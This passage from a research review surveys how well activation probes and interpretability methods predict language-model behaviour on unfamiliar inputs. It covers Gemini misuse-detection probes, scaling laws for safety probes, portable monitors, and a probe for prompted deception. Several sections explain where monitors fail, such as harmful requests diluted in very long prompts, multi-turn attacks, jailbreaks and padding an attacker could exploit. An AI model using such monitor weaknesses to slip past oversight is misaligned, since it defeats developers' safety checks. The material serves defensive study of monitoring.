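| MMLU | Exam questions with options A to D | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a fifth option that reads "The correct answer is A" |
| Harry Potter | The model has to pretend not to know the series, then say which book a passage is from | Longer passages; an instruction to begin the answer with "Book:" |

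None of these changes should matter to someone who understands the task. Huang and colleagues picked changes that lowered the model's accuracy. For example, typing errors in the price question reduced it from 96% to 80%. Each test set contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the right answers are the positives for the AUROC.

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. In the price task, the hypothesized algorithm has two internal variables: P, whether the price is above the lower bound, and Q, whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true. The method works as follows, with made-up prices:

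1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, use DAS to find the subspaces that hold P and Q. Huang and colleagues found P around layers 8 to 10 and Q around layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the price.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, such as whether an item for 7 lira costs between 5 and 10 lira, and record the activation in the subspace for P.
3. Take a familiar prompt with a price of $3 and bounds of $5 and $10. Here P is false and Q is true, so the model answers no.
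4. Rerun the familiar prompt with P's activation from the new prompt. P should now be true, so the answer should change to yes.
5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts, and do the same for Q.

The score for the new prompt $x$ is the share of the $k$ reruns that give the expected answer:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer in rerun $i$ and $y_i$ the answer that the algorithm predicts. If 18 of 20 reruns come out as expected, the score is 0.9, which suggests that the model computed P properly and will answer correctly. If the lira sign disrupted the comparison, the copied activation might change only some of the answers, and the score would be lower.

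The method needs an algorithm for the task, $k$ extra runs per prompt, and the value that P should have on the new prompt, but it needs no examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues allow researchers to infer such values from either the prompt or the model's answer to it. Only the second way is useful in practice for catching errors, because a researcher who works out the value of every variable from the prompt already knows the right answer and could compare it with the model's.

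Value probing takes less computation than counterfactual simulation. The researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the value of P from its subspace, then applies it to the new prompt and uses the probability of the more likely value as the score. A score of 0.98 suggests that the model will answer correctly, while 0.55 suggests that it will not. An activation that clearly encodes the wrong value also gets a high score, which may be one reason value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation.

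Huang and colleagues compared both methods with two established ones. Confidence scores average the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Correctness probes learn from labelled right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC in seven of the ten shifted settings, with the best confidence score for each:

| Shifted setting | Confidence score | Probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation |
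|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, lira | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

They report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods but don't specify whether this is relative or in points. It is probably 13.84 points over the plain confidence score, which averages 0.72 across the ten shifted settings, so counterfactual simulation would average about 0.86. The gain is smaller against the best earlier method in each setting. Across the seven settings above, those best scores average 0.80, compared with 0.88 for counterfactual simulation.

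In-domain tests would have favoured the probe on the price task, where its AUROC was 0.955 against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. With lira, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The 0.856 depends on extracting the yes or no from the model's reply. Comparing the first tokens of the reply instead gave 0.624, no better than the probe.

The advantage is small on MMLU, where confidence scores were slightly ahead in-domain (0.810 to 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little the exam questions have in common. Law and algebra questions share only the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm covers how the model picks a letter, not how it finds the answer. On the reworded Harry Potter questions, the lead of 0.033 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

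The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores also depends on the size of the shift. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues varied the country that the two example cities came from. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score tied with counterfactual simulation at 0.93. When the cities were in Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the confidence score fell to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. The main experiments use shifts chosen for their effect on accuracy, so the average gain from counterfactual simulation would probably be smaller on milder shifts.

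Part of the advantage comes from probing the right place in the network. When Huang and colleagues moved the correctness probe from the last token to the location of the causal variable, its average AUROC on the shifted versions of the price task, IOI and RAVEL rose from 0.70 to 0.81. It hardly changed on the other two tasks, because their causal variable is already at the last token.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

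Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt, so it evaluates an answer the model can already give. A stricter forecast uses only what the model does on familiar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made such forecasts for 270 small transformers they had trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid.

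Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket close before it has opened:

$$o(j) \geq c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

In the training data, the two rules always agree, so a model can learn either:

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Type in training data? |
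|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| `(()))` | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| `())(()` | Valid | Invalid | No |

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings of the third type. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Only three rejected every string, as the nesting rule requires, but 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 used a cruder rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These 18 models can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones.

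To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at how much attention the end-of-string token pays to each earlier position. In some heads, the attention weights separated positions where the string so far had more closing than opening brackets from all other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position, and they predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

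Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 32% had no such head, so the forecast missed them. A model can also implement the rule with nearly uniform attention, so the absence of a hierarchical head is weaker evidence than its presence.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of ranking models that had played no part in fitting the predictor:

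| Basis of the forecast | AUROC, random held-out models | AUROC, models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They predicted the rule best when the predictor was trained on similar models, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when it wasn't. The internal signals lost less accuracy. The five attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, don't measure nesting, yet they predicted the rule as well as the interpretable pattern did. The forecast therefore needed information from inside the model, but nobody had to understand that information.

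A second experiment used 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned English grammar moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb moves "doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules. Models with an early attention head that picked out the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences tended to follow the grammatical rule, and this attention pattern predicted which models would do so with an AUROC of 0.76.

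### Predictive value without a supporting role

Li and colleagues tested whether a pattern predicts a rule because it helps to carry the rule out. They forced the heads in the bracket models to attend equally to all earlier tokens. They distinguish two types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets are in surplus. Sign-matching heads do this only if the whole string ends with such a surplus, and otherwise attend more to the remaining positions.

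Both types of head are more common in models that follow the nesting rule. Removing the attention patterns weakened the models' adherence to the rule in those with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but strengthened it in those with sign-matching heads. Li and colleagues found a similar but weaker result when they changed one head at a time, and the result also held when they used average attention instead of equal attention.

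The two findings are compatible because one compares models that have a sign-matching head with models that don't, while the other compares the same models before and after disabling the head. Suppose models with the head reject 80% of the unfamiliar strings on average and models without it reject 30%. Having the head then predicts that a model has learned the nesting rule. If disabling the head also raises the first group's rate from 80% to 88%, the head was making those models follow the rule less often.

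Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to track nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A model that tracks nesting has to represent where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A head could pick up this information and push the output towards the wrong answer while the rest of the network applies the rule. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers. An anaesthetist can use this association even though changing a patient's hair colour would not change the response.

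However, the reversal occurred in heads that showed the sign-matching pattern on the unfamiliar strings, and a forecaster sees only the familiar ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. Some heads also changed type, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured surplus positions on unfamiliar ones. The bracket experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern used for the forecast worked against the rule.

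The question-forming models are a clearer case. The researchers identified the heads using familiar sentences. The heads' pattern was predictive, but disabling the heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads may still have contributed when intact, because other heads sometimes take over after such interventions.

Causal tests on familiar inputs can also understate how much a model component matters on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket models, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed the results on unfamiliar strings substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24.

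### Do causal features predict best?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its output can reliably signal its behaviour. The question-forming models are evidence that other features can too. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already used the bracket task in a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, to question whether explanations of behaviour must rest on interventions. A causal role isn't sufficient for prediction either. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer subspaces with high IIA predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

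Both studies are compatible with the weaker claim that causal features are usually better predictors than other features in the same model. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right, whereas Li and colleagues predict which of many models follow a rule. To learn that a pattern accompanies a rule, researchers need many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is known. They can train 270 tiny transformers for this purpose, but not that many large language models.

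Someone with a single large model needs another reason to expect a pattern to remain informative on new inputs. If the output depends on a feature, a fault in the feature is likely to affect the output, whereas a by-product can stop matching the rule without any visible effect. This favours starting with causal features, but their effects can change with the input, so their forecasts still need checking. Huang and colleagues suggest using predictive AUROC to choose between two candidate subspaces with similar IIA.

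### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Causal features can also be used without a hypothesized algorithm. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The researchers asked whether a model does better on verbal problems when it uses the same parts of its network as for digits.

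To find these parts, de Varda and colleagues used attribution patching on MLP units at the last token of the prompt. They paired each problem $x$, such as 44 + 22, with a version $x'$ that has the signs flipped, 44 − 22. Let $M$ measure how strongly the model prefers its own answer to $x$ over its own answer to $x'$, scaled to equal 1 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$. The numeric circuit $S$ is the 1% of units with the highest average attribution scores on problems in digits. It is a set of units without specified connections. A verbal problem's loading on this circuit is

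$$\text{loading}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and the derivative is taken on $x'$. Because $M$ uses the model's own answers, the method requires no answer key and works even if most of the answers are wrong.

In every model, the English circuit overlapped with the numeric circuit more than the Spanish and Italian circuits did. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. These overlaps are low but well above the roughly 0.005 expected from two random sets of 1% of the units. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 in Italian was not statistically significant with 13 models.

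Loading also predicted which individual problems a model solved. Its median correlation with correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. De Varda and colleagues also copied the circuit's activations from the original problem into the run on the flipped version, and measured how far the model's preference shifted back to the original answer. The shift tended to be larger on problems that the model solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much stronger than for random units.

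The model almost always answered incorrectly when loading was low. It was right more often when loading was high, but success was still uncertain. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. A plausible reason is that the numeric circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer, since the model might still misread a number word or write the result incorrectly.

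However, some of this asymmetry follows from the low accuracy. For a model of median accuracy in Spanish, always predicting failure would be right about 82% of the time. De Varda and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the outcome, which automatically rises as the chance of success goes from near zero towards one half. Showing that low loading is especially informative about failure would require problems that the model solves about half the time.

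For Llama 3.1 8B, the data were rebalanced so that the model answered 80% of the problems in each format correctly. A circuit found in any one format then predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. Circuits found only on wrongly answered numeric problems had little or no predictive value. This could mean that the circuit has to be found on problems the model answers correctly. But there were only 400 wrong answers to find it on, compared with 1,600 right ones, so the circuit may have been less accurate for that reason.

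On the original problems, they compared loading with probes and confidence measures, again on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes learned to predict correctness from 2,000 numeric problems and reached an AUROC of at least 0.92 on problems of that kind. On verbal problems, loading explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as either probe. The strongest competitor was the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

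| Language | Variation explained by loading | Variation explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy takes much less computation than loading and needs no circuit. It is the better starting point if the goal is only to catch errors, though loading adds some information beyond it in all three languages. Loading is mainly useful for helping to explain an error, by showing that the model didn't engage the units it uses for digits. *Inside-Out*, a study of vision transformers, proposes using circuits in a related way, to choose between models and monitor them when the new data has no labels.

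### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The competition proposed by Štefánik and colleagues applies this kind of forecast to much stronger models. Each case pairs an olympiad problem and a model that solves it with a type of change to the problem. Entrants predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. The correct label is 0 if the model fails on most of the changed versions and 1 otherwise, and the score is the share of labels predicted correctly. The organizers exclude cases where the model's results are not clear-cut.

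For each original problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from the problem's inputs, so the organizers can generate new versions with known answers. The changes include rewording, new variable names, irrelevant information and typos. Some versions omit a necessary premise, and the model has to recognize that the problem has no solution. In preliminary tests, typos lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on one problem from 60% to 30%.

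The plan is to use at least eight of the best models from the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems. With 150 training problems and 30 private test problems, eight models give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for methods such as SAEs that take a lot of compute to train on large models.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the last input token was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its chain of thought was right 69% of the time. Random guessing gives 50%. The variation between test folds was large, at 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so it is uncertain which baseline is more accurate.

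A high score wouldn't necessarily show that interpretability had succeeded, because entrants may use any statistics of the model's outputs as well as its activations. They have up to an hour on eight GPUs per problem, and the published rules don't appear to forbid rewording the problem and running the model again. An entry that did this would measure robustness directly without interpreting anything, so it would be a useful baseline for the others.

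Entrants could also base predictions on which model is being tested and ignore its internals on the problem at hand, because the public validation set covers every type of model in the test set and so lets them learn which models are generally fragile. Similarly, Li and colleagues' training settings predicted well until they were applied to new models. The organizers plan to report accuracy for each model and each type of change, which should help reveal this. The test set is also small. At 70% accuracy, 240 independent cases would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and these cases are not independent because they come from only 30 problems.

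The published timetables differ. The website by Štefánik and colleagues gives October 25, 2026, as the deadline for entries. The proposal lists a final deadline of October 1 but also has the main phase running until November 1. It schedules the final leaderboard for December 1, and both sources put the workshop in mid-December.

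## Deployment conditions: long inputs, real traffic and new models

In the tests so far, researchers chose each distribution shift and knew the right answer for every input. Once a developer uses a probe to monitor a product, the inputs come from users, who paste in whole codebases, spread a request over several turns and ask about things that no training set covered. The developer also replaces the model from time to time, and the old probe may not work on the new model's activations.

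*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with unfamiliar inputs. Its probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult even without a distribution shift, because legitimate security work can sound much like an attack.

### Combining scores over a long input

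The probe has to turn the activations of all the tokens in a prompt into a single score. The simplest way is to score every token and take the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w \cdot h_j$, where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$. A harmful request of 100 tokens then has half the weight in the average for a 200-token prompt, but only 1/9,000 of the weight for a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the long prompts in this study.

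An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It first passes each activation through a small network, giving $y_j$, and then computes

$$\sum_k \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_k \cdot y_j)\,(v_k \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_k \cdot y_j)}.$$

In each head $k$, the learned vector $q_k$ sets a token's weight and $v_k$ sets what the token contributes to the score. This weighting helps, but a long input can still dilute a harmful request. In a made-up example, each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request has a weight of 1,000 and every other token has a weight of 1. The request gets 99% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 10% among 900,000.

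Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by taking only the highest-scoring token in each head:

$$\sum_k \max_j\,(v_k \cdot y_j).$$

However, a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger it 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would trigger it 59% of the time.

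As a compromise, the probe selected for further tests slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes the attention-weighted average within each window and takes the highest result. Averaging each token with its neighbours reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a real request can fill several windows.

They trained these probes only on short prompts, except for one attention probe that also saw long ones. They also set the thresholds on short prompts. The table includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each input:

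| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 30.5% |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
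| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

The two averaging probes fail almost completely on long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. In Kramár and colleagues' own figures, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged practically none of the long harmless prompts, although they write that it raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

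Error rates on short inputs would not have predicted the attention probe's failure on long prompts, since it missed about as many short attacks as the selected probe. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes do very well on public datasets whose training and test examples come from the same distribution. A benchmark without a length shift could therefore favour a design that is useless on long prompts.

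The long prompts are partly artificial. The researchers made them by having Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request, then placing the request before, after or, for some attacks, between the repositories. The results may not carry over to long legal documents or logs of an agent's actions, where harmless passages could affect the probe differently.

The evaluation was not entirely out-of-domain either. The researchers fitted the selected probe's weights without long prompts, but they chose its design after comparing test results. They also found a competitive design with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the final one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. The score that guided this search left out jailbreaks and long harmless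 prompts. The researchers don't say that it left out long attacks, so it is unclear whether those were new to the search.

### Other shifts and the need for varied data

The study also changes the source of ordinary traffic between training and testing. It trained the probes on requests from one Google product, set their thresholds on non-coding requests from another, and tested them on coding requests from that second product. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of these coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a past data breach happened.

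Conversations that become malicious only after several turns were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them, even though the training data contained synthetic examples. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. On published jailbreaks, which were absent from training, the selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks and the averaging linear probe missed 70%. Attacks adapted to evade detection remained a problem for every classifier.

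Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their results across the full range of shifts support this, since no change to how a probe combines token scores solved all of them. For length alone, either one was enough. The selected probe worked on long prompts after training only on short ones, and the attention probe caught long attacks once it had trained on some. Training on long prompts increased the training cost 22-fold, which is a practical reason to prefer the new architecture. The losses on multi-turn attacks show that including a kind of input in the training data doesn't guarantee good results on it.

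Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. The percentages suggest that the test sets had 231 long attacks and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations. If so, the selected probe missed seven long attacks and the moving-average probe missed four. To check whether the selected probe was reliably better than the baselines, the researchers resampled the results of 100 training runs per design. The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples. This check accounts for chance variation between training runs, but not for chance in the selection of test prompts.

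They kept the run with the lowest validation error for each design, but other runs often did much better on the test sets. The validation data contained only two kinds of short prompt, so validation error gave little indication of which run would do well on other inputs. Choosing a good design had a much larger effect than choosing a good run.

The study ranks the classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The attention probe scores 3.5% and MultiMax 5.4%, where lower is better, so the attention probe ranks higher even though it missed 88% of long attacks and MultiMax missed 0.4%. The weights are reasonable because attacks are rare and false alarms affect ordinary users, but the average hides a failure that an attacker could exploit by adding text.

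False alarms matter because they can far outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. Suppose one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million such prompts, the selected probe would catch 97 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 12,300 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues also tested a combination in which Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts whose probe score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Sending Gemini about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

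### Scaling laws for probes

A developer planning a probe for a new model has to decide how many examples to label before knowing how good the probe will be. In the Anthropic study *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for formulas that predict a probe's quality from the model's size and the number of labels.

Most public safety datasets were too easy or too small, so the researchers built six new ones with up to a million labels each. The tasks are to detect false statements, agreement with a user's false claim, violations of a given policy, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmful requests hidden in data that an agent reads. Each dataset consists of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a question about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes is paired with a harmless one about "stage money" notes.

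They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to one million labels. One type of probe reads the last token at a single layer. The other, CC++, reads all layers at every token and takes the maximum of the smoothed token scores. The error is $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so random guessing gives 0.5.

With a million labels, the error falls as a power of the model's size:

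$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For CC++ on false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest.

With $D$ labels, the error lies between chance and this floor:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

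The constant $B$, about 3,400 in this case, sets how many labels the probe needs. For a hypothetical Qwen2.5 model with 16 billion parameters, the floor is about 0.08. The fraction equals one half when $D = 3{,}400/\sqrt{16} = 850$, so 850 labels bring the error halfway from 0.5 to the floor, to about 0.29. With 10,000 labels, the error would be about 0.11. The formula for labels is not itself a power law, and it needs one more constant to fit the last-token probe well.

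The laws have the same form across model families and tasks, but their constants vary. On false statements, doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3. A developer therefore has to fit the constants on several smaller models of the same family and for the same task. Wu and Wei tested this by predicting the next larger model's error from at least three smaller models. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit.

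Models of neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, so Wu and Wei also compared the law with a baseline that repeats the error of the largest model already tested. The law was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline.

### In-domain laws

Wu and Wei train and test each probe on the same dataset, so all of these errors are in-domain, with one partial exception. For false statements and agreement with them, they hold out whole types of fact, so the probes are tested on statements about who is married to whom but not trained on them. For the other four tasks, they hold out only individual pairs or pieces of content. The test requests are new, but the jailbreak templates and injected documents come from the same pool as in training.

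The pairs remove many shortcuts, such as a difference in topic between harmful and harmless requests, but they may leave others. Claude wrote both the harmful requests and their harmless twins, and some words appeared more often on one side. Even after corrections, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 7,377, or about 1.4% of all pairs. This is a weak cue, but the test set comes from the same process, so a probe could score higher by using it.

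The laws therefore predict how well a new probe on a larger model in the same family will do on more data of the kind it was trained on. They don't predict how a fitted probe will do on another dataset, or how large its transfer gap will be. More labels from one source could even widen the gap if they help the probe learn cues specific to that source, a problem Sim and Park's ordinary probes seem to have had.

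The same limit applies to using the laws to choose a probe. Wu and Wei fitted them on Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters and predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model. It did so at 9,100. But they cut the inputs to CC++ at 512 tokens, so the result does not show which probe would be better on a prompt as long as those in the Gemini study.

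Further training of the model is another shift. Wu and Wei fitted the laws on base models, while products use models trained further to follow instructions. On the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, the laws for the last-token probe overestimated its error in all 56 combinations of model size and number of labels, by 0.084 on average. The probe did better than predicted, but the result shows that the laws' constants can change even when the model's size and family don't. Refitting the size law on the instruction-following models worked well.

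Researchers could also use the datasets to test transfer. Three of them contain the same harmful requests, which appear alone in one, inside a jailbreak in another and inside an agent's data in the third. A researcher could train a probe on plain requests and run it unchanged on held-out requests in all three forms. The difference in error would show how the surrounding text affects the probe, and repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the transfer gap follows its own scaling law.

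### Moving a probe to another model

Wu and Wei train a new probe for every model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tries to avoid this. Reusing a probe is difficult because two models can represent the same information in different coordinates, and their activations may have different numbers of dimensions. The paper therefore describes each activation by its angles to the activations of shared examples, called anchors.

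Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, with one input at 30° and two anchors at 0° and 90°. The input's angles to the anchors are 30° and 60°. If a second model has the same arrangement rotated by 45°, the input is at 75° and the anchors are at 45° and 135°, but the input's angles to the anchors are still 30° and 60°. A probe that uses only those angles works on both models.

In general, for anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the new representation of an input $x$ is

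$$R(x) = \big[s(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, s(g(x), g(a_k))\big], \qquad s(u, v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one vector, so layers don't have to be matched between models. The final representation always has $k$ numbers, whatever the model's size. To move a probe, the developer runs the new model once on the unlabeled anchors, then applies the old probe to the new model's angles.

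This works only if the two models arrange the examples similarly, which the study tests on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the probe predicts which answer is correct. On two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, it predicts whether another model would label the exchange unsafe. The table compares transferred probes with anchored probes trained on the target model. The last column gives the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that the transferred probe keeps.

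| Dataset | AUROC, trained on the target | AUROC, transferred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, two options | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% |
| MMLU, four options | 0.948 | 0.933 | 97% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.841 | 0.735 | 69% |
| BeaverTails, selected source | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat, selected source | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |

The trivia figures average over all the models a probe could come from. For the safety datasets, the table gives the result for the source probe that transferred best among the other models, where labels were available. Choosing this probe requires no labels from the target.

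*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the AUROC above chance on average, but the loss is large on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. This may be because the models differ more in which misconceptions they repeat than in which exam questions they answer correctly. A probe trained on the target model still did well on TruthfulQA, so the target model did contain the information.

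Changing the description reduces performance only slightly by itself. On the target model, anchored probes were within 1.6 points of ordinary probes on all the trivia and safety datasets. In the study, they also held up better than ordinary probes when developers updated a model. But someone replacing a monitored model would still need at least some labels from the new model to check the old threshold.

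### A deception signature across model families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used a similar method to look for a representation of deception shared by different model families. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B about 24 facts, once plainly and once with an instruction to give a false answer as part of a role-play. He described each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 neutral anchor prompts, then trained a probe on each model and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC across the six transfers was 0.933.

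The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, though, so a probe could succeed by detecting length. Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. The AUROC from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0, which means the probe now gave honest prompts higher deception scores than prompts for lies.

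The filler changed Phi-3's activations much more than the other models'. Nyoma therefore can't tell whether the original transfer depended on length or the filler caused a new problem, and calls the result only partly robust. The title page and abstract describe the signature as robust to prompt length, but that claim is based on other tests, mostly within a single model.

Even the transfer that survived may not reflect a shared representation of deception. The control adds filler only to the honest prompts, so it removes one difference between the classes but introduces another. Every prompt that elicits a lie also still contains the role-play instruction, and a probe may detect that instruction instead of the lie, as with other prompted deception. In a separate test, Nyoma trained on role-play and tested on a bluffing game in a different family, or the reverse, with an average AUROC of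 0.821. This makes it less likely that the probe relies on one template, but both formats still ask the model to deceive. A better comparison would use honest answers from the same role-play, with prompts of the same length.

### What developers disclose

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Their paper is unusually informative about validation because it gives error rates for each shift, including those on which the probes did badly. But the rates come from prepared test sets. To estimate how many attacks a deployed probe misses, a developer would have to label a sample of the live prompts it let through. Because attacks are so rare, this sample would need to be very large unless the developer had another way to find likely misses.

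The scaling laws come from another large developer, but they concern research datasets and base models, so they don't validate a monitor in use. These studies don't establish whether Anthropic and OpenAI ran out-of-domain tests on any tools that read the activations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards for the two models, both from September 2026, still need to be checked for this. An overall detection rate alone would not answer the question, because the Gemini results show that such a figure can hide near-total failure on one kind of input.

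## Designing a benchmark that compares methods on transfer

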